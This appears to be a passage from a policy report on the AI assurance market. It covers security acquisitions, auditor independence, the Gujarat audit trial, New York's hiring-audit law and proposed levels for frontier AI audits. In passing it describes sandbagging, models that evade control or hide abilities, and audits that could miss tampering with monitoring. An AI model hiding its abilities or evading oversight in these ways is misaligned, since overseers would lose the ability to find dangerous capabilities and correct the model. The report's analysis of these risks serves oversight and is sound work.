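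CAISI's later work has focused mostly on capabilities and security. It has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It also worked with the British institute on a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, under which developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach, though officials still wanted to understand the models' security implications.

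Neither institute sells anything, so their new names are not evidence of how vendors respond to having customers in many regimes. Each government changed its institute for its own reasons. The joint test of Kimi K3 supports one premise of the hypothesis, that governments find it easier to work together on security than on fairness. A vendor could benefit if the two institutes later recommend the same methods for testing cyber capabilities.

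### Security companies buy the start-ups

The table lists the main purchases but leaves out Cisco's 2024 purchase of Robust Intelligence. Most of the prices come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and those for 2026 come from Otto, who cites the Wall Street Journal. Several prices are estimates. Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush* gives the dates of the 2025 deals.

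| Date | Buyer | Start-up | What the start-up adds | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications | $650 million |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Management of AI-related weaknesses | $105 million |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of how staff use generative AI | $250 million |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | AI governance within a network security product | $300–350 million |
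| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Defences around running models | $180 million |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Safeguards for running models and agents | $300 million |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Monitoring and protection of AI use | $260 million |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Red teaming | Not reported |
| May 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | A gateway that controls agents | Not reported |
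| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | Monitoring and explanation of agents' behaviour | $400 million |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Automated attack tests | $95 million |

Most of these products protect or monitor systems in use, and only some test them in advance. The deals are also a small share of the security industry's mergers and acquisitions. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

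The buyers explained the purchases mainly in terms of attacks and control. Palo Alto Networks (2025) wanted to use Protect AI to defend a "dynamic new attack surface". CrowdStrike (2025) planned to secure the data, models, agents and identities that companies use for AI. Zscaler's chief executive said SPLX would help it secure the whole AI lifecycle on one platform, according to SecurityBuzz's *Zscaler’s SPLX Acquisition Marks the Next Phase in AI Lifecycle Security*. Companies write announcements to please customers and investors, so these statements are better evidence of how the buyers sell the products than of why they bought them.

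Forrester, a research company, draws the most direct link to fragmentation. It argues that protectionist policies make selling to a large company look sensible for a young vendor that cannot build products or hire staff to meet every country's sovereignty requirements. If so, fragmentation would affect assurance by changing who owns the testing companies. A start-up that tests for both attacks and bias might sell because it cannot afford offices and data centres in ten countries, and the security company that buys it might keep only the tests its own customers want. Gartner warned in February that consolidation could leave users with products that no longer meet their particular needs. But Forrester gives no data on why founders sold, and it also names tight security budgets as a reason.

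Companies outside the security industry were also buyers. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming tools (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026)). More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo's products, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). In August, Anaconda, which makes developer tools, bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance features (SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026)).

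The software company Red Hat bought the testing company Chatterbox Labs in December 2025. Chatterbox's software checks predictive models for robustness, fairness and explainability, and can block toxic or biased prompts. In its announcement, Red Hat said the purchase added "security for AI" to its products. In answers to customers' questions, it described the same software as a way to show that models are safe, transparent and compliant with global regulations. Only counting how often vendors use the word "security" would show a shift here, even though the product still included the fairness tests.

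### Other explanations

Attacks alone might account for the growth in AI security. Older security tools cannot recognise prompt injection or tampering with a model, so companies would need new ones even if every country had the same law. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection. An American executive order of June 2026 told agencies to speed up AI-enabled cyber defence and to prioritise prosecuting attacks that use AI (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The same month, the administration temporarily limited foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways to jailbreak it, according to the Wilson Center. A developer that could lose its foreign customers over a jailbreak has good reason to pay for attack tests.

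The timing slightly weakens this explanation. Security companies made most of the purchases in the table before break-ins by AI agents became public in 2026, so they were anticipating attacks as well as responding to them.

Companies' budgets could push assurance toward security as much as threats do. Many companies already have a chief information security officer with staff, money and a list of approved suppliers, but few have a comparable budget for AI fairness. Forrester tells these officers that AI security features are coming to platforms they already use, so a company could get them by renewing a contract. A vendor that wants to sell to these officers has reason to market its product as security, whatever it tests. AIUC, for example, consults a consortium of corporate security leaders on its standard for agents. If budgets are the main cause, vendors would describe their products in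 terms of fairness when selling to personnel departments, even at companies that operate in 20 countries.

American politics has also made it riskier to build an assurance business on bias rules. When he announced the change to CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. According to the Wilson Center, an executive order in December 2025 created a process for identifying state AI laws the administration might challenge, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge them in court. A court could strike down a state's bias rules after a vendor has built a module for them, whereas no comparable campaign threatens demand for security tests.

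The political explanation is hard to separate from fragmentation, because a dispute between Washington and the states is a difference between regimes. Replacing the state laws with a single federal standard that did not mention bias would help distinguish the two. Fragmentation within the US would fall, but vendors would have even less reason to sell bias tests. If security's share then rose further, that would point to politics.

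Finally, AI systems have changed. A chatbot's wrong answer can mislead someone, but an agent can also delete files or send money. Palo Alto Networks (2026) named unauthorised actions, data exposure and unchecked costs as new risks of letting AI act by itself when it completed its purchase of Portkey. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, partly to protect companies that use coding agents (Arghire, 2026). If agents explain the shift toward security, it should be strong in products for agents and weak in those for software that scores loan or job applicants.

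These four explanations have more direct support than the fragmentation hypothesis because buyers, analysts and officials have cited them. But people may not know or admit all their reasons, and a vendor that drops a bias module for a small market has no reason to announce it.

### Evidence against the hypothesis

Rules for frontier models overlap across jurisdictions on more than security. The EU's code of practice includes loss of control among the risks that signatories must evaluate. Illinois counts a model's evasion of control as a possible catastrophic risk. The White House accord commits six companies to controls that monitor their models' behavior as well as their resistance to attack. An assessor that tests whether models evade control could therefore sell that work under all three.

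This market may soon grow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams that monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They are due to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could also spend most of its time on familiar security controls, so the contracts will be a better guide than the pledges to what auditors examine.

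Bias testing also survives where a single customer or law explicitly requires it. New York City's law supports a small group of specialist auditors. When British police ordered tests of facial recognition, the National Physical Laboratory hired a private company as a subcontractor, according to Karner and colleagues. Their interviewees in defence, security and policing worried about miscarriages of justice and loss of life as well as attacks, so even organisations whose purpose is security may want much more than security tests. The New York and British examples each come from a single regime, so they are compatible with the hypothesis, which concerns vendors that sell into several.

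Vendors that cover many rules are a better test of whether fragmentation pushes assurance toward security. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of ten governance platforms, Credo AI and LumeNova named the most rules, five each. Both included New York City's bias audit law and a Colorado rule on insurance, and neither listed a specialised security standard. OpenLayer, which named four, did list one. Vanta may cover far more, but most of its list is not public. In this small sample, the platforms that named the most rules gave more attention to discrimination than the others. But a list of supported rules does not show how much a vendor spends on each, and some may need little more than a questionnaire.

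A vendor can also build a single test of harmful behaviour for several regimes. AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts, covers 314 categories of risk taken from government regulations and company policies. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) ran AirBench and four other sets of tests on 26 small language models. Such tests are easy to repeat but can be hard to interpret. In most of the five sets, an automated judge gives 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an unclear one. A model that answers every prompt with gibberish would score 0.5, the same as one that refuses half of the harmful requests and carries out the rest. The paper found so many unclear answers that changing how they were counted changed the models' rankings considerably. Poor measurement could push vendors towards security even if every country agreed on what counts as harm, because a tester can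 at least show that a particular attack worked.

The latest purchases suggest that security companies are also moving into other kinds of assurance. CrowdStrike agreed to pay about four times as much for Fiddler as for Dreadnode. Fiddler's software checks for invented answers and changes in an agent's behaviour, and keeps records for auditors. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote that "safety is the bigger opportunity". He meant letting AI run at full speed inside a business with a human in control, and he announced a switch that lets people stop any agent. That kind of safety protects the company that owns the agent. It would do little for a rejected job applicant, because the agent could rank applicants unfairly while staying under full control.

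### Data that would separate the explanations

A researcher could start with archived copies of vendors' product pages, recording which tests each vendor offered in the year before and the year after it entered a new regime, and comparing the change with that at similar vendors that entered none. Suppose security tests rose from 40% to 55% of the tests offered by vendors that expanded, and from 42% to 52% among those that did not. Of the first group's 15-percentage-point increase, 10 points would probably have happened anyway, and fragmentation might explain the other 5.

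Even those five points could be misleading. Vendors with good security products may find it easier to expand abroad, in which case security would be the cause of their expansion. The researcher should therefore check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before anyone expanded, and leave out vendors that had recently changed owners. The researcher should also classify the tests, since the Chatterbox case shows that a vendor can change a product's label without changing what it checks.

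| Explanation | Where security's share should rise most | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Vendors that have just entered more regimes | Archived product pages and dates of first sales |
| More attacks | All vendors, soon after major incidents | Monthly sales and incident reports |
| Security budgets | Products that security departments pay for | Invoices by department |
| American politics | Vendors that sell mainly in the US, from 2025 | American and European versions of product pages |
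| Agents' new powers | Products for agents | Sales by type of AI system |

Sales records would be better evidence than product pages, which cannot show how much vendors spend or what customers buy. Few vendors publish these records, but companies that bought testing start-ups know which features they kept or dropped, and a regulator reviewing such a merger could ask for a list. Two governments could provide a clearer test by adopting the same measure of bias. If the hypothesis is right, vendors that sell in both countries should invest more in bias testing, even if attacks, budgets and agents stay the same.

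## Can a company choose the easiest assessor?

In most regimes it can, because the company usually chooses and pays its own assessor. An assessor known for leniency can therefore take customers from a stricter one. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in India found that this arrangement produced many false reports, and that a different arrangement led to more honest reports and less pollution. The evidence on AI auditors comes mainly from New York City, where researchers can see only the audits that employers publish.

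### How a lenient assessor wins business

Suppose the vendor of the bank's hiring software has offers from two assessors, each charging $30,000. The strict one fails 40% of products like this one and the lenient one fails 5%. A failure would cost the vendor $200,000 in delayed sales. Including the fee and the risk of failure, the strict assessor costs the vendor $110,000 on average and the lenient one $40,000. Even if the strict assessor worked for free, it would cost the vendor $80,000 on average, twice as much as the lenient one.

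An assessor can be lenient without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the client's choice of test data or interpreting an unclear rule generously. Choosing a certifier because it is likely to approve is called forum shopping. In opinion shopping, a company asks several auditors for their views and hires the one with the most favourable view, which can work even if all of them are honest. If each auditor has a 10% chance of passing a weak product, and their judgements are independent, a company that asks three has a 27% chance of finding one that will pass it. If it asks twelve, the chance is 72%. Real auditors' judgements are more alike than independent ones, so the gain would be smaller, but a larger pool still helps the company.

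Differences between regimes enlarge the pool of assessors a company can choose from, because some regimes restrict who may do the work far more than others. The EU allows only notified bodies to carry out its compulsory third-party checks, while New York City does not license its auditors. A company whose assessment is required by law must use an assessor who qualifies under that law, but one that only wants a report to show customers can hire from wherever the rules are loosest, as long as its customers don't know the difference.

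Experts also disagree about what makes an assessor independent. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls an assessor "third-party" only if it has no contract with the company it assesses. By that definition, most firms in this market are second parties. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) accepts a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Several of the people who wrote it worked for BABL AI, which sells audits.

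The White House accord on frontier models does not settle whether a company can choose the easiest assessor. Desai criticises it for not defining who counts as an independent assessor, and wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. These rules would still let developers choose and pay their assessors. They would also benefit Desai's company, Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments.

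### What buyers can infer from the choice

A company that always picked the most lenient certifier might find that nobody believed the certificate. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analysed this problem for owners of technologies and other ideas in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, the owner chooses a certifier, the certifier studies the product, and users decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the owner's interests compared with the quality that users get. Users allow for this, so the owner wants the friendliest certifier that users will still trust.

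In an invented example, buyers think a product could leave them anywhere from $60,000 worse off to $40,000 better off after paying its price, with every amount in that range equally likely. On average they would lose $10,000, so they will not buy it without a certificate. The vendor can choose among three certifiers, and buyers know how strict each one is.

| Certifier | Approves products worth more than | Chance of approval | Average value if approved | Will buyers buy? |
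|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | −$50,000 | 90% | −$5,000 | No |
| Moderate | −$35,000 | 75% | $2,500 | Yes |
| Strict | $0 | 40% | $20,000 | Yes |

The vendor chooses the moderate certifier because its certificate is just credible enough to sell the product. Almost half of the products this certifier approves would still lose their buyers money.

A company would choose the strict certifier if buyers had a lower opinion of its product. If they expected anything from a loss of $80,000 to a gain of $20,000, they would still expect an average loss of $7,500 after the moderate certifier's approval, so they would buy only with the strict certifier's approval. An unknown start-up may therefore need a stricter assessor than a famous company whose products buyers already trust.

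This discipline depends on buyers knowing how strict each certifier is. If buyers thought all three were equally strict, the vendor would choose the very lenient one and have a 90% chance of approval. Many buyers of AI assurance cannot judge the testing behind a certificate, so the market probably discourages leniency less than the model implies. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) found that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests, but doing so may put off the technology owners whose business it needs.

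Even well-informed buyers may not reward a certifier for being strict about bias in hiring software, since rejected applicants bear most of the cost.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, regulation doesn't always improve on private choices, and partial regulation can make society worse off. But an owner with a limited range of certifiers has to make more concessions to users than it would like, so rules that let in more kinds of assessor could reduce the pressure on a vendor to improve its product.

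### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly audits to the state regulator. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different arrangement that the researchers tested with the regulator. The existing system had many safeguards. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees, and each team needed recertification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports. Even so, factories, auditors and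 the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

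1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

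The researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report a false reading of this kind. They also reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did.

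Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

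The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random will still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. A higher fee alone does little if a factory can secretly pay for a better report. Back-checks alone are a weak deterrent if an auditor still needs the factory to rehire it. Some evidence from outside the random comparison suggests that accuracy pay improved reporting in the second year.

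AI auditors who depend on their clients for repeat business have a similar incentive to slant their reports in the client's favor. Suppose a slanted report gains an auditor $20,000 in future work, and a regulator back-checks one report in five. If back-checks always detect the slant, honest reporting is more profitable only when an auditor who is caught loses more than $100,000. Without back-checks, even a very large penalty would have little effect.

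The effect on AI products is harder to predict from the trial. In Gujarat, a second auditor with the same equipment could repeat the measurement. New York's bias calculation is even easier to repeat, given the same records and version of the software. But in Gujarat the law also set a limit, and the regulator could close a factory that exceeded it. New York's law sets no limit, so more honest audits might change what employers report without changing which tools they use.

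### What New York's audits show

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Wright and colleagues, reports the first large search for audits under the city's hiring law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each as if they were applying for a job. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 267 of these employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

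Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer may have no such tool, may consider its tool outside the law's narrow definition, or may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases from a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

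Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination. But auditors in a related interview study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might withhold an audit because a bad result could help someone sue it, while the city's fines are small. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the search began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

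*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, collected 116 audits by 11 auditors, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the 2.3% in the earlier paper, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is low. Since many employers publish audits with some bad results, fear of lawsuits cannot explain every missing report.

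Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, also found large differences in how auditors worked. Some audits randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants, which reveals little about how the software treats real ones. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Some auditors therefore looked likely to provide an easy audit, but the study did not examine whether employers chose them for that reason.

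The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, almost all by the same auditor. An employer shopping for a better opinion might have switched, but one that had already found a lenient auditor would have stayed. To detect opinion shopping, researchers would need to know which auditors an employer approached and rejected, and what unpublished reports concluded.

The law leaves room for such choices. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that the experts and practitioners interviewed disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and concluded that the law does not clearly define an independent auditor. Most interviewees called the 0.8 level a flawed target but said they had to address it to satisfy clients. This shows that clients influence what auditors pay attention to, but it is not evidence that auditors changed their results.

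The city has done little to check employers' compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's consumer protection department had found one. The department struggled to identify breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

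These figures concern employers' compliance and the city's supervision, not the auditors' leniency, but they suggest that an auditor had little reason to fear that the city would find a poor report. That may change, because the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and would gain customers from stricter enforcement.

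### Would qualifications or a clearinghouse help?

Most proposed remedies set standards for assessors but still let the client choose its assessor. The table compares five of these remedies with the system in the Gujarat trial.

| Remedy | What someone checks | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | An individual's knowledge and skills | The client | The client |
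| Process certification | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | The client | The client |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality | The client | The client |
| California's register | Registration details and complaints | The client | The client |
| Proposed US clearinghouse | Whether an auditor meets minimum standards | The clearinghouse | A fund from industry fees |
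| Gujarat trial | A sample of the auditor's readings | The researchers, at random | A central fund |

DSIT considered the first three for the UK and favoured professional certification in the near term. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security and its specialisms. Certification could help customers identify assessors with suitable training, but it needs courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet. The 15 professionals and experts interviewed for *Going pro?* generally supported certification or accreditation but disagreed about who should provide it. Groves and colleagues concluded that neither was a "silver bullet".

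Process certification would give customers a clearer idea of what they were buying. A firm might earn a quality mark for its bias audits, but many assessments combine several methods to suit the client, so a mark for one method would cover only part of the work. Accreditation covers the whole firm, and British customers can already look up accredited certifiers in a public database. Accreditation is currently of limited value because accredited firms have few AI standards to certify against. Both schemes are based on international standards, so both could also help British assessors sell abroad.

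Gujarat's auditors had degrees and official certificates, and many still reported false readings. Qualifications can exclude people who don't know how to do an audit, but they do little to stop a competent auditor from being lenient to please a client. They become more useful if someone checks the work, because a lenient auditor can then lose their certificate. California will be able to remove auditors from its register after a complaint, but it may receive few complaints, because the client has no reason to object to a lenient audit and the report need not be public.

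Lam and colleagues list safeguards that address the client's influence more directly, including bans on selling other services to audit clients, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor. They also suggest that the company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, since auditors may be poor judges of their own testing. This could save money, but they acknowledge that an auditor who runs the tests may be less likely to rubber-stamp the result.

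The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly, which would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat system. Government oversight of audit firms would also need something like back-checks, since an assigned auditor can still do careless work.

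Paying the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out and hire its own auditor, unless customers or the law required it to use the clearinghouse. The proposal also warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies, which could extend to a federal clearinghouse and its choice of auditors.

Governments already use several versions of this idea. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies were more involved where potential harm to outsiders was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. Private firms check the security of radio devices under public supervision. For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly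 in safety-critical tests of models and leave many audits of governance and security to private firms, which a public body could appoint from a pool. The paper compared how the regimes are organised and did not measure which work best.

### Cost, small firms and immature methods

The main objection to stricter schemes is their cost. DSIT cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because it was too expensive. A similar delay could make an AI certificate useless if the vendor replaced the model before the certificate was issued.

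A cheap audit can also be poor value. The fee in the Gujarat trial was almost twice the usual price, but the usual price was too low to pay for the measurements. A regulator could limit the cost by requiring full audits only for systems that can do serious harm, and by back-checking only a sample of those audits.

Fixed costs burden small assessors most. If accreditation cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure), a specialist with ten clients would have to add $6,000 to each bill, while a large firm with 300 clients would add $200. Large firms might then take over the market and leave companies with fewer specialists to choose from. Assigning assessors centrally could offset some of this disadvantage. In Gujarat, the researchers gave auditors work in proportion to the number of teams they had, so a small firm could get clients without a sales department. A clearinghouse could do the same and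 use its funds to help new firms pay for accreditation.

Small developers face a similar problem because they spread the cost of an audit over fewer sales. Desai warns that if they can't afford to take part, the scheme will leave gaps across the market, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. Fees based on revenue would also help, but larger companies would then subsidise their competitors' audits.

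DSIT also worries that certification could lock in immature methods, because an assessor who had paid to have a method certified would have less reason to adopt a better one. Certifying people partly avoids this problem, since a qualified auditor can change methods. *Going pro?* recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, so a certifying body could update its requirements for testing language models without rewriting those for hiring software.

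Back-checks work well for catching an auditor who misreports what the agreed test found, but they don't solve this problem, because a second auditor who repeats a bad test will get the same bad answer. For example, New York's rules for scoring tools have auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. Two honest auditors could both find that the groups do equally well at the median and miss a large gap in who gets interviewed.

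## Does this market build the capacity to oversee the most capable AI?

This market builds only some of the capacity needed to oversee the most capable AI. Commercial AI assurance teaches people to test systems and handle confidential evidence, both of which frontier audits require. But it does little to give outsiders access to developers' systems, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. Its customers also have little reason to pay for the harder methods that would catch a developer or a model hiding something.

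Oversight capacity is the ability to find serious problems in AI systems and get someone to act on them. Its five parts are people, methods, access, independence and authority. Suppose a new model could help an attacker shut down a power grid, but deliberately performs badly on what look like tests, which researchers call sandbagging. An overseer would need people who suspected this, a method that revealed the hidden ability, access to a version without safeguards, enough independence to report the result, and the authority to delay the release. An expert team with excellent tests can't find the problem in a model it can't access, so the market could greatly improve one part without improving oversight much.

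### What carries over to frontier models

| Part | What commercial assurance adds | What frontier oversight also needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Testers, interviewers and report writers | Specialists in deception, biological weapons and the inner workings of models |
| Methods | Attack tests and sampling of records | Tests for abilities that a model or developer may hide |
| Access | Secure ways to share secrets | A right to see unreleased models and training records |
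| Independence | Conflict-of-interest rules and a wider range of clients | Income and access that survive a bad report |
| Authority | Customers who may refuse to buy | Someone who can order a fix or delay a release |

The market does pay for training. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, studied the skills AI auditors need. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use. Each firm therefore teaches the skills its own customers pay for. A tester who has spent a year trying to make AI customer-service agents leak data could learn to attack a frontier model's safeguards, but a consultant who has spent that year adapting policy templates has practised little that a frontier audit requires.

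*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows methods from penetration testing and financial auditing. Penetration testers search creatively for weaknesses and combine small ones into a serious attack. Financial auditors separate a company's own statements from the check on them, and distinguish error from fraud. In a frontier audit, the system card, which the developer publishes about a new model, would correspond to the financial statements, and the developer's safeguards would correspond to the internal controls. But financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, and a frontier audit that copied them would have the same weakness.

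Policy templates and compliance dashboards are the least useful of this market's products for overseeing the most capable AI. A dashboard might show that a developer has approved its safety framework, trained its staff and filed its test reports. An auditor could use it to find the documents, but it could mark every requirement as met even if the model had a hidden ability.

Some leading developers already pay for SOC 2 reports, but even good conventional security work leaves a gap, as outside checks on how well developers protect their model weights are far less mature. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the safeguards customers see.

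Commercial practice is more helpful on handling evidence. Companies planning a merger often let a "clean team" read secret material in an isolated environment and keep its members away from decisions where they could misuse it. Auditors could work the same way. OpenMined, which makes software for private data analysis, has also tried secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. These are protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The trials covered only small, non-production systems. Such tools remove a developer's reasons for refusing access, but they don't require it to grant access.

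Ordinary clients can also make a frontier auditor more independent. People in other professions often worry about a firm's independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist whose only clients were six frontier developers would get about 17% of its fees from each on average. If it earned half its income from banks and hospitals, each developer's average share would fall to about 8%.

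Large customers also have some power to push for audits, because they can refuse to buy an unaudited model. This power only affects developers that want to sell to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a developer that does not prioritize sales to businesses.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe anything from a few weeks of queries to years of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

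| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions of a model, some of its reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; deliberate concealment |
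| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and computing records; any relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
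| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Suppose a developer says its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. A level 1 auditor would send requests to the model and might confirm the figure for one version. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that customers get the version it examined. A level 3 auditor could discover that the developer's researchers use another version with no safeguards. At level 4, the auditor could find such a version even if managers had tried hard to hide it.

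The paper calls the mistake in the first of these audits an abstraction error. The auditor is right about the part it examined, but readers take the finding to cover the whole company. Developers run many models at once and often change the filters, tools and instructions around them, so a true finding can mislead people within weeks.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* placed the best existing work at level 1 and most evaluations below it. One of its few examples of level 1 work came from METR, a non-profit evaluator, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw an unredacted version of a key document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Levels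 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. They therefore have an interest in demand for deeper audits, although they also describe current practice as shallow, which is unflattering to evaluators.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle at level 2. At $1 million, an audit would cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois, a small sum for any large developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts more emphasis on missing standards and unfinished methods for protecting trade secrets.

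The obstacles at levels 3 and 4 are mainly technical. An auditor would need a trustworthy record of how the developer used its computers, so that a secret training run would show up as missing computing time. It would also need to monitor models continuously for changes. Level 4 would also require hardware that can prove what it has run. Ordinary customers, such as a bank buying hiring software, have no use for most of this, so they will not pay to develop it.

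### Who evaluates frontier models now?

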